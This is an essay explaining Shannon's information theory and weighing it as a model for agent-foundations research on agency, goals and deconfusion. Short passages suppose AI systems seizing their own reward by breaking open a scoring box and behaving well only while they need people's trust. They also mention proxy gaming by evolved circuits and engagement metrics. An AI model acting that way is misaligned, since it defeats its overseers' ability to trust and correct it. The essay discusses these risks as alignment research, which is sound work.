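# Shannon's information theory as a precedent for making agency, optimization and values precise

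## What Shannon's 1948 theory says

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that works out how far a sender can compress a message and how fast a noisy line can carry it. It dates from 1948, when Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the everyday word "information" a unit, a formula and theorems that engineers could use. Some researchers in agent foundations hope to do the same for "agency", a kind of work they call deconfusion. Their field looks for a mathematical account of agents, goals and reasoning, mostly to help make artificial intelligence safe. Judging whether agency can be made precise in this way requires knowing what Shannon proved, and most of that takes little more than logarithms and a calculator to follow.

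### The model

Before Shannon, engineers designed each system for one kind of message and one medium, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Claude Shannon Invented the Future*. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* used one diagram for telegraphy, telephony, radio and television. In the diagram, a source produces a message. A transmitter, which engineers now call an encoder, turns the message into a signal that suits the channel, which may be a pair of wires, a band of radio frequencies or a beam of light. Noise alters the signal in the channel. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message from the altered signal and delivers it to the destination, which is a person or machine.

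A communication system succeeds if it reproduces the sender's message at the receiving end, exactly or nearly. Shannon considered the meaning of the message irrelevant to this engineering problem. He treated the message only as the sender's selection from a set of possible messages. The designer does not know which one the sender will select, so the system must work for all of them.

According to Quanta Magazine, two decisions matter most in this model. Shannon separated what the engineer designs (the encoder and decoder) from what the engineer has to accept (the source and noise), and he described the source and noise by probabilities.

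People don't write English by choosing symbols at random, so modelling a writer as a random source needed some justification. Shannon justified it by generating imitation English in stages. He began with 27 equally likely symbols, the letters and the space, which produced gibberish. He then matched the frequencies of letters in English, then the frequency of each letter given the one before it, then given the two before it, and finally moved to whole words. To choose the letter after a given one, he opened a book at random, read until the given letter appeared, and wrote down the next letter. When he chose each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English, the output included the phrase "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

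Shannon concluded that a complicated enough random process can stand in for a real source. He based this only on how six short samples looked, but the theory needs only a weaker claim, that long stretches of output have stable statistics, so the frequencies an engineer counts in a sample also hold for the rest. He called such sources ergodic and assumed sources were ergodic unless he said otherwise.

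### Entropy and the limit on compression

Information is simplest to measure when all messages are equally likely. Picking out one of a teletype machine's 32 symbols then takes five yes-or-no answers, because log₂ 32 = 5, so each symbol carries five bits, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A logarithm is a suitable measure because it adds when the numbers of possibilities multiply. Two punched cards have the square of one card's number of states, but intuitively they hold twice as much information, and the logarithm of the number of states also doubles. Ralph Hartley, also of Bell Labs, had recommended this logarithmic measure in the 1920s.

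Real sources favour some symbols over others. A symbol with probability p then carries log₂(1/p) bits, more the rarer it is, and the entropy of the source is the average of that quantity over its symbols:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon worked through a source that emits four letters independently of one another:

| Letter | Probability | log₂(1/p) | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
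| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. Each codeword has exactly log₂(1/p) digits, so the average codeword length is also 1.75 digits. A fixed-length code (00, 01, 10, 11) uses 2 digits per letter, which adds about 250 digits over 1,000 letters. The shorter code needs no separators between codewords, because no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, 0110100 can only be split into 0, 110, 10, 0, which decodes to ACBA.

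Quanta Magazine's *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* explains entropy through guessing games. H is the number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser needs on average. A letter picked at random from the alphabet takes 4.7 questions. A letter from English text takes 2.62, because some letters are common and the earlier letters of a word give hints about the later ones. In the 1948 paper, Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, and reported that several independent methods agreed on the figure. One method was to delete letters from a text and see whether a reader could restore them.

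By Shannon's source coding theorem, a code can bring the average number of binary digits per symbol as close to H as one likes, but not below H if the receiver must be able to recover the message. No such code for the four-letter source can average 1.7 digits, because that is below the source's H.

Counting the likely sequences shows why. In 1,000 letters from this source, about 500 will be A, 250 B, 125 C and 125 D. Any one sequence with those proportions has a probability of 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰, so there can be only about 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them, out of 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Shannon proved that the total probability of all the other sequences shrinks towards zero as messages get longer. An encoder can therefore number the likely sequences, using about 1,750 binary digits, and give the rest longer labels that hardly affect the average length. With noticeably fewer digits, there would be too few labels for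 the likely sequences.

Chen (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Shannon's Information Theory*, derives the entropy formula by counting sequences. Chen counts the ways to arrange a long sequence in which each letter appears in proportion to its probability p, applies Stirling's approximation for factorials, and divides the logarithm of the count by the sequence's length. The result is −Σ p log₂ p.

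The four-letter example is a lucky one, since every probability is a power of one half and the code lands exactly on the limit. A less obliging source emits 1 with probability 0.11 and 0 with probability 0.89. Its entropy, for which MacKay (2003) uses the name "binary entropy function" and the symbol H₂, is

H₂(0.11) = 0.11 × 3.184 + 0.89 × 0.168 = 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500 bits.

An encoder that handles these symbols one at a time still has to use a whole binary digit for each. Encoding them in pairs reduces the average to 0.66 digits per symbol, and encoding them in threes reduces it to 0.55. These figures use the best possible code for each block size, which Huffman worked out after Shannon's paper appeared. Shannon's own method uses at most 1/N digits per symbol more than H for blocks of N independent symbols. An engineer can therefore get as close to the limit as the job requires by using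 longer blocks, but the encoder has to wait longer for each block to fill.

### Noise and capacity

Shannon also considered channels that make errors. If a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred, it transmits less than 990 bits of information a second, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon illustrated this with the extreme case in which noise flips half of the digits at random. The received digits are then unrelated to the ones sent, so the channel transmits no information and the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin. Subtracting the errors would still give a rate of 500 bits a second.

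The proper deduction is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is in hand. Write X for the symbol that goes in and Y for the one that comes out. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X for somebody who knows Y; Shannon's name for it was the equivocation. Subtracting it from the entropy of the input gives the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

which is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It works equally well the other way round, as H(Y) − H(Y|X). In the example with one error in a hundred, the equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so 919 bits a second get through.

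Shannon backed this definition with a theorem showing that the equivocation measures how much extra information the receiver needs to correct the errors. In the theorem, an observer sees both what was sent and what was received, and sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. If that channel's capacity equals the equivocation, the observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, which is impossible with any smaller capacity.

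A sender still has some freedom, namely how often to use each input symbol. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any such choice can give:

C = max I(X;Y), in bits per use.

A binary symmetric channel flips each bit with a fixed probability, independently of all the others. MacKay's *Introduction to Information Theory* gives a noisy disk drive as an example. If the probability is 11%, the onlooker's list of errors, with 1 for a flip and 0 for none, is the same as the 11% source above, so it has an entropy of 0.500 bits per symbol. That uncertainty doesn't depend on what the sender does, so H(Y|X) = 0.500. The sender can only affect H(Y), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when 0 and 1 are used equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.500 = 0.500 bits per use.

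So a line that gets 89 bits in 100 right can carry, at best, half of what a perfect line carries. The same calculation for other flip rates shows how poor a guide the share of correct bits is:

| Bits that flip | Bits that arrive correct | Capacity (bits per use) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.919 |
| 11% | 89% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.000 |

The last row is not a misprint. A channel that flips every bit does no harm, since the receiver can flip them all back.

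### Reliable messages over an unreliable line

Up to this point capacity is only a definition, and one may fairly doubt that it corresponds to anything an engineer can do. The obvious defence against noise is to repeat oneself. MIT News gives the example of sending the string 001 three times over, so that a single error stands out against the two good copies. On the 11% channel, a majority vote among three copies of a bit goes wrong when noise flips two or all three of them:

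3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ = 0.034.

The error rate falls from 11% to about 3.4%, and the line now runs at a third of its speed. More copies help, slowly:

| Copies of each bit | Rate (message bits per use) | Errors after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.00005% |

Both columns approach zero together. According to Shannon, however, errors can vanish without the rate of transmission vanishing too. He wrote of the opposite expectation, "This is by no means true."

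According to Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem, there are codes at any rate below the capacity C that make errors as rare as one likes. At any rate R above C, every code leaves at least R − C bits of uncertainty per use. On the 11% channel, a good enough code can send 0.49 bits per use with only one error in a million, so a user who needs that reliability doesn't have to drop to 0.04. Reducing errors to one in a billion requires longer blocks but not a lower rate. Capacity is therefore a single number. Shannon remarked that if greater reliability did require a lower rate, a channel would have a different capacity for each frequency of error that a user was willing to accept.

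Shannon's paper includes one concrete code that does better than repetition, found by a method of Richard Hamming's. It sends blocks of seven digits, four of which carry the message. The encoder sets each of the other three so that a certain group of four digits has an even sum. The receiver checks the three sums, writes 0 for even and 1 for odd, and reads the result as a binary number, which gives the position of the wrong digit (or zero if there is none). Shannon applies the code to a made-up channel where each block has either no error or one wrong digit, with all eight possibilities equally likely. There it corrects every error and runs exactly at capacity, 4/7 of a bit per use. On the 11% channel, two or more of the seven digits flip in about 17% of blocks, and the code cannot correct those blocks. No other code at the same rate could be reliable on that channel either, since 4/7 is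 more than its capacity of 0.5.

Errors can vanish at a fixed rate because noise is fairly predictable in bulk, even though it is unpredictable bit by bit. Of 1,000 bits sent through the 11% channel, about 110 will flip, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways for that to happen. Each transmitted block might therefore turn into any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ blocks, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible received blocks. If these sets of 2⁵⁰⁰ are not to overlap, there is room for only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, so the sender can choose among 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, which amounts to 500 bits in 1,000 uses. Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, presents the limit this way in *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, the memorial article by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues.

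Even with room for that many fans, someone still has to find a way to pack them. Shannon avoided this problem by picking the codewords at random. For a rate of 0.45, the sender draws 2⁴⁵⁰ random blocks of 1,000 bits, one for each message, and gives the receiver a copy of the list. The decoder looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in about 110 places, as the true one does. Any other codeword differs in about 110 places only by chance, with a probability of about 2⁵⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. There are about 2⁴⁵⁰ other codewords, so the expected number of false matches is about 2⁻⁵⁰, which is negligible. In general, for blocks of n bits, the expected number is about 2 to the power −n(C − R), which goes to zero as n grows for every rate R below C.

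Decoding can still fail if the noise flips many more than the usual 110 bits, because wrong codewords may then come within range. At this rate, that happens to a few blocks in every hundred when blocks are 1,000 bits long, and to fewer than one in a million when they are 10,000 bits long.

This error is an average over every possible random list. If the average is tiny, at least one list must do at least as well, so a good code exists. Shannon pointed out that nearly all the lists are good. He also admitted that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit series of codes that approaches the limit. The random lists are no use in practice, because each has 2⁴⁵⁰ codewords, or more than 10¹³⁵, and no machine will ever store or search that many.

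The argument that no code can beat the limit, which mathematicians call the converse, is much shorter. Suppose a source produces C + a bits per use and some code gets the remaining uncertainty below a. The mutual information between input and output would then be greater than C. But C is by definition the largest possible mutual information, so no such code exists.

Shannon only outlined several of his proofs, and some mathematicians complained. Golomb and colleagues relate that others, including Khinchin and Wolfowitz, later made the proofs fully rigorous. Fifty years after Shannon's paper, Cover judged that all of its assertions were correct.

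Engineers took a while to absorb the result. In the same memorial article, Andrew Viterbi, who later invented one of the standard decoding methods, calls the hard limit on reliable transmission the "most unexpected" part of the 1948 work. He says the profession understood it poorly, partly because Shannon had averaged over codes instead of building one, as an engineer would expect. According to Quanta Magazine, engineers had until then mostly seen their task as restoring a distorted signal as accurately as possible, and the move to probabilities came as a total shock.

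The repetition table suggests why intuition goes wrong. A majority vote protects each bit separately, using only three or five copies, and in so small a sample the share of copies that noise flips can be far from its average. A good code spreads every message bit over the whole block, and in a long block the share of flipped bits is very likely to be close to its average. Once the rate has dropped to C, making errors rarer requires more delay and computation but no further drop in rate.

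### Limits that no design can beat

Both coding theorems have the same form. Each gives a limit that no design can beat and proves that some design comes as close to it as one likes. Such a result is a two-sided theorem. Either half would be much weaker alone, because a bound that no design can approach might be loose, and a good design without a bound leaves open whether a better one exists. Together, the two halves show that the limit depends on the problem and not on the designer's skill. The limit also helps engineers decide where to spend their effort. Quanta Magazine observes that a compression algorithm far from the entropy is worth working on further, while one close to it has little left to gain.

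Together, the two limits determine how many times the channel must be used for each letter. The four-letter source produces 1.75 bits per letter and the 11% channel carries 0.5 bits per use, so sending the letters reliably takes at least 1.75 / 0.5 = 3.5 uses per letter, and some schemes come as close to 3.5 as desired. The fixed-length code with 25 copies of every digit takes 50. An engineer can also split the work with no loss of rate, by first compressing the source down to its entropy and then protecting the resulting bits against noise. The compression can be designed without knowing anything about the channel, and the noise protection without knowing what the bits represent.

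### The axioms, and how little Shannon rested on them

Expositions of the theory often introduce entropy through a list of requirements that a measure of uncertainty ought to meet. The list is Shannon's own. He asked for a function H of the probabilities such that:

1. H changes continuously as the probabilities change.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H grows with n.
3. When somebody makes a choice in two stages, the total H is the H of the opening stage plus the average H of the stage that follows.

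Shannon illustrated the last requirement with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly or in two stages. The first stage is an even choice between the 1/2 outcome and the other two together. Half of the time, a second stage then decides between those two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The uncertainty should be the same either way. The entropy formula meets this requirement, giving 1.459 bits directly and 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits in two stages.

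Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p meets all three requirements, where the constant K sets the unit. His proof starts with equally likely options. Choosing among eight is the same as making three successive choices between two, so the measure for eight must be three times the measure for two, and the same rule holds for other powers. Among functions that increase with the number of options, only the logarithm follows this rule. Unequal probabilities then reduce to equal ones. For example, six equally likely options can be sorted into groups of three, two and one. Choosing one of the six takes log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Choosing within a group takes log₂ 3 bits half of the time, log₂ 2 bits a third of the time, and nothing for the group of one, which averages 1.126 bits. The choice between groups, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, must therefore take the remaining 1.459 bits, which matches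 the formula. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

Directly after stating the theorem, Shannon wrote that it and its assumptions are "in no way necessary for the present theory". He said he included them chiefly to make his later definitions more plausible, and added: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications."

The rest of the paper bears Shannon out, since none of the coding proofs uses the axioms. He used the source coding theorem to justify reading H as a rate of producing information, the theorem about the onlooker to justify the equivocation, and mainly the noisy-channel results to justify the definition of C. A different set of reasonable-sounding axioms might have singled out a different formula, and the axioms alone would give no way to choose between the two. The coding theorems do, because they show that the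 four-letter source needs 1.75 binary digits per letter, whatever properties one wants a measure of uncertainty to have. Axioms for agency, however natural they looked, would leave the same choice open until somebody proved what follows from them.

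## The case that Shannon shows what agent foundations could achieve

Researchers in agent foundations who cite Shannon want to do for "agency" what he did for "information", not to borrow his axioms. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, named this kind of work "deconfusion", which he described as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had published its first research agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014.

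### What deconfusion means

Soares's example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he no longer had the problem, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700, not because he had become a better mathematician than his predecessors.

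Soares emphasizes that one person's deconfusion can pass to other people. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to record what he understood about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell read them and condensed them into three lines. Archimedes could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone could teach it. Soares argues that both fields began to grow quickly only when people could write the intuitions down and pass them on accurately.

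Soares wants the same for AI because he expects machines smarter than people to exert enormous forces of optimization, which somebody will have to aim. Yet he admits that he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if pressed to explain "optimization" or "aiming". Programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, so nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world, however fast the computer. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits has a badly wrong picture of the real world but still reasons about it, while a Go program doesn't. Soares has no answer, and he takes this as a sign that the field cannot yet state the problem it is trying to solve.

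He also concedes that people can build powerful AI without clear concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works, and humans pursue ice cream and use birth control instead of maximising their descendants. Engineers who train neural networks by trial and correction could likewise produce a capable system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for. Deconfusion is supposed to help people direct such systems, and may not help build them.

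A sceptic may ask how anyone can tell that deconfusion has happened. Soares wrote that for now one had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Adam Shimi, another AI alignment researcher, proposed adding that one always deconfuses a concept for some application, even if only to satisfy curiosity. The researcher looks for a version of the concept that helps with that application and is built from better-understood ideas, rather than for the concept's essence. This helps answer the sceptic, because one can then check the result by using it.

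Shannon fits the amended definition very well, since he justified his definitions by what they implied for reproducing a message. The application is harder to name for agency. "Aiming" an AI system is an obvious candidate, but Soares lists this among the things he is confused about.

### Problems that a computer the size of Jupiter could not solve

Three years before he defined deconfusion, Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, described a way to find confusions. MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would be "unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". Soares most often simplifies the challenge by assuming unlimited computing power. Suppose somebody has a Jupiter-sized computer, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, and wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows what program to write. A faster computer wouldn't help,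 so Soares concludes that people don't yet understand some part of the problem.

He contrasts this with computer vision. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could do well as follows:

1. It treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. It discards the hypotheses that don't match what the box has done so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones among those that remain.
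3. It gives the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest.

This is a limited version of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. It is wildly impractical, but it shows that people know how to solve vision in principle. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan might be to break it open and make it award full marks for ever.

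The procedure fails for diamond because the world provides no score. The program would have to count the diamond in each hypothesis, but the hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no labels for carbon atoms. Even a program that found the atoms would need to keep its goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares reported that MIRI had found neither a deep insight nor a clever hack that solved this.

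Soares's historical example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. Poe was right, but one of his reasons was mistaken. He wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess does. In 1950 Shannon published a paper on how to program a computer to play chess. In principle, a program can follow every line of play to its end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards to the best move. Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years later, by Soares's count. It never computed the full tree of moves, but its designers used game trees and backtracking search, concepts that Poe lacked.

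So *MIRI's Approach* cites Shannon for his chess paper, and Soares doesn't mention information theory in that essay. It is also not among the examples of successful deconfusion that he listed in 2018. His other precedents in 2015 are Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation that proved useful once engineers had built computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations after capable people had spent centuries running into paradoxes.

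Chess is the weaker of the two examples Soares could have taken from Shannon, because the rules already define exactly what counts as winning. Poe was confused only about how a machine could pursue that goal. The concept of information, by contrast, was itself vague.

The 1948 paper also contains the kind of solution that Soares recommends. Shannon used a random list of 2⁴⁵⁰ codewords, which no real machine could store, to prove that reliable transmission at that rate was possible. Engineers could then look for codes that were practical to run. Information theory therefore supports Soares's argument better than the example he used.

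### How a field recognises the right framework

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, appeals to information theory. In a published dialogue, Altair and Elizabeth Van Nostrand discuss how a field acquires its first paradigm, meaning a framework and methods that its members share. Altair expects agent foundations to get one when somebody publishes a framework to which readers respond, "Oh yeah, they nailed it. Let's go with this," rather than by explaining a mass of data.

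Altair's precedents are Turing and Shannon. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians agreed that some calculations were "effective methods", meaning that a person could carry them out, but they had no agreed definition of the term. Turing described a simple machine that follows instructions step by step. Other mathematicians found the description compelling, and the rival definitions turned out to cover nothing that his machines could not compute. Shannon, in Altair's telling, also described his concept convincingly, derived it from intuitive axioms and proved theorems that were clearly going to be useful. "Everyone read his paper and was immediately deconfused about information," Altair told Van Nostrand. Altair already has an intuitive concept of an agent and hopes to find its formal description in the same way.

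Andrew Viterbi remembered a profession that poorly understood the central result of Shannon's paper, some mathematicians objected to the proofs, and Shannon himself put little weight on the axioms. Much of what Altair describes as recognition must therefore have been slow persuasion by theorems. This matters because an empty framework can also seem right to its readers. Altair acknowledges in the same dialogue that people can feel deconfused when their beliefs make no sense. He answered "Oh, no" when Van Nostrand asked whether agent foundations was yet reducing anyone's confusion.

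Van Nostrand defines a paradigm differently, and her definition is harder to meet. It requires a single solution to problems that people had believed were unrelated. Newton's physics explained both the falling apple and the moon's orbit, and plate tectonics explained mountains as well as the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Her definition doesn't depend on readers' reactions, and Shannon's theory meets it easily.

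### One resource for every kind of message

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, thinks this unification was the real discovery. Early in the twentieth century, a company that ran both telegraph and telephone lines faced a different engineering problem with each. A telegraph line only had to distinguish high voltage from low, so a relay (a magnetic switch) could turn a noisy pulse back into a clean one. A telephone line had to amplify a continuously varying voltage without distorting it, which required vacuum tubes. An engineer of the time would have said that different signals need different hardware, and that sending a message with high reliability over a noisy line would waste most of the line's capacity.

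Shannon showed, in Wentworth's words, that this is "basically false". Bits can represent any signal, and with a suitable encoder any line can carry those bits at close to its best possible rate. The result holds for long messages, so hardware may still have to differ where delay matters, as in conversation.

The binary channel that flips 11% of its digits shows what this means in practice. Its capacity is 0.5 bits per use, so at 1,000 uses a second it carries at most 500 bits a second. The engineer may spend those bits on anything:

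| Message | Bits per symbol | Most symbols per second |
|---|---|---|
| English, counting only how common each letter is | 4.22 | 118 |
| English, also using the earlier letters of each word | 2.62 | 190 |
| The four-letter source A, B, C, D | 1.75 | 285 |
| A source that emits 1 with probability 0.11 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

Any mixture is possible too, and giving up one letter in the top row always frees enough capacity for about 2.4 letters from the four-letter source. Capacity is therefore fungible, meaning that any unit of it can replace any other. Wentworth concludes that channel capacity is a natural resource, comparable to money or energy. Using it requires an encoder and a decoder, just as using money requires a trading partner and using energy requires a machine.

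Wentworth cares about this because of what it suggests about agents. Information often has to pass through channels with limited capacity inside a system, for instance between departments of a company or cells of an organism. If competition or evolution has improved the system for long enough, we would expect it to use that capacity efficiently, since any spare capacity could go towards more profit or more offspring.

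Information theory also provides a way to read expectations off a design. The best code gives a message of probability p about log₂(1/p) digits. Conversely, a codeword of L digits suits a message that the designer expects with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The fixed-length code 00, 01, 10, 11 is therefore the right one for a designer who thinks that A, B, C and D are equally likely. They aren't, and the code averages 2 digits per letter where 1.75 would do. The missing quarter of a digit is the exact price of the mistaken belief. Information theorists call this price the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for true probabilities p and expected probabilities q it is

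D = Σ p log₂(p/q).

Belief is one ingredient of agency, so a small part of the subject already has exact terms. The calculation doesn't help with goals, because whoever wants the messages sent has already decided what the code is for.

Of all the arguments from Shannon, fungibility seems to me the wrong place for caution and the right place for ambition.

Before 1948, a telegraph pulse and a voice on the telephone seemed as different as a thermostat and a chess player do now, but Shannon showed that the information in both could be measured in bits. The variety among agents is therefore weak evidence against a common measure for them, though this is no evidence that one exists.

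### Fields that run on approximations

In a comment on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell objected that Soares had misjudged what kind of field AI is. In traditional computer science, a problem has a right answer, and researchers look for an algorithm that finds it. Cannell compared machine learning with computer graphics, where programmers combine a few simple principles with many special-case approximations. Graphics programmers test whether a new technique beats an old one instead of trying to prove it, because the trade-offs between accuracy and computation are too complicated.

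On this view, assuming unlimited computing power can misdirect research. Cannell's example was the simulation of an infinite universe. Someone who assumes vast computing power may miss the workable method, used in some games, of making the amount of computation independent of the world's size. Another commenter applied the point to the diamond problem. AIXI has a single true model of the world, so it matters a great deal what happens to "carbon" when that model changes. A system with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them, so Soares's question would have to take a different form.

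Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact answers, and would be astonished if the solution to world-modelling did not involve a lot of statistics. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned from hand-built databases of logical statements using many ad hoc rules. Their builders could also have said that the world is messy and that only complicated heuristics would ever work, but in Soares's view they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others later formalised probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and this made a whole class of ad hoc solutions obsolete. Soares believes that AI still lacks other tools as important as these.

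Cannell answered that graphical models had quickly displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Complicated hand-written systems remained in use for decades in robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and fighter jets, until neural networks began to replace them.

Cannell's account of how capable systems come about has held up well, and by 2018 Soares himself was writing that people could reach powerful AI without coherent concepts. People still dispute whether trial and error can make such a system safe. Soares had described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It would have failed anywhere else, and tests on a simulated board without radio waves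 would never have revealed the problem. Cannell proposed testing AI systems while they were still childlike and propagating the safest designs. Another commenter replied that a system might behave well only as long as it needed people's trust.

Communication engineering is also full of approximations. Designers still trade delay and computation against errors, but Shannon's theorems give them a limit against which to measure each compromise. Cannell's argument overlooks that a field can rely on approximations in practice and still have an exact theory. But graphics, as he describes it, has no such limit, so the Shannon precedent applies only if agency is more like communication than graphics.

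### An inquiry without experiments

People often ask researchers in agent foundations what experiments they plan to run. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why the question seems out of place. Agents are real, so the work isn't pure mathematics, but Altair studies them almost entirely by trying to formulate and prove theorems. The powerful agents that the field worries about don't exist yet, and building one as a test would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks that people already have enough information about agents, having spent their lives among them, but don't yet understand it. The closest comparison is the theory of computation. People designed the first general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

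One reader replied to the essay that people hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful, but not about the far larger amount that never did. The reader added that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive concept that can be formalised neatly. The reader also argued that researchers already have agents they can experiment on: humans and current AI models, which are easy to query. If a theory of agency applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it about anything more powerful.

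Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that came more from thinking than from measurement, including Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory. The reader added that most experiments fail too, and that counting failures ignores how much the successes were worth. The critic replied that these ideas had succeeded because scientists tested them and threw out what didn't work.

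Information theory gives each of them some support. Shannon didn't need experiments to prove the coding theorems, but he worked at a telephone company's research laboratory, knew from existing systems what engineers needed to calculate, and used printed books to see how well random processes imitate English. Altair believes everyday experience of agents can guide a theory of agency in the same way. Perhaps it can, but an engineer can count the errors on a line, and knowing many people doesn't provide measurements like that.

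Altair also wrote that Turing had studied computation to build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing disagreed, saying that the 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert and that its use to computer builders came later. Altair conceded not being very confident about the history. The correction fits Shimi's account of deconfusion well. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to define what a procedure is, so he had a definite application for his definition.

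In the same discussion, Altair said the goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little more than three years of work, there was no theory to test yet, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

### If machines can prove the theorems

AI has since changed which part of this work is slow. AI systems now settle conjectures that had defeated mathematicians, such as Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a non-profit, in 2026 to work on the theory of AI alignment with heavy use of automation. Its founders cite the Erdős result, but write that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and that AI systems don't yet judge definitions as well as the best human researchers do.

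Mathematicians with no stake in agent foundations have described their work in similar terms. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that he knew one of his theorems was true and easy to prove as soon as he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold and finding the concepts to express it. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. The historian of computing Rodrigo Ochigame told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may come to put more emphasis on creating definitions and setting research directions.

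If they are right, agent foundations could benefit. The theorems that followed from Shannon's definitions showed that the definitions were useful, but working out what a definition implies has usually taken skilled people a long time. With machines proving theorems, a researcher could try many definitions of "agent" and drop the ones that lead to nothing useful.

In *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) describes one part of the field where this has begun, the study of programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic by Martin Löb implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Every term here has an exact definition, and Duclaux and colleagues have built an automated pipeline that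 writes computer-checked proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

"Goal" and "belief" have no such definitions. Levine asks mathematicians to define them precisely enough to measure whether an AI system has goals and beliefs, and what they are. He illustrates the problem with undefined terms using a content recommendation system that is supposed to benefit its users. If its designers leave "benefit" undefined and instead measure the time users spend on the platform, content that makes people angry or addicted will score well.

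It isn't clear how much AI models can help with finding the definitions themselves. One researcher, whose colleague gives them tasks at least once a day on average, described their usefulness in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026. The models were good at retrieving known facts, often useful for code, and sometimes able to finish a technically dense proof. On anything novel they were almost always useless, and strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Asked later about newer models, the researcher said that AI had begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically, even before the newest model, but otherwise still served mostly as a better search engine. Another participant, who was still testing the newer models, was undecided. Levine has found such models more useful. In the comments on *Mathematicians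 are Feeling the Doom* (2026), he reports that Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey, and he has published them for mathematicians to work on.

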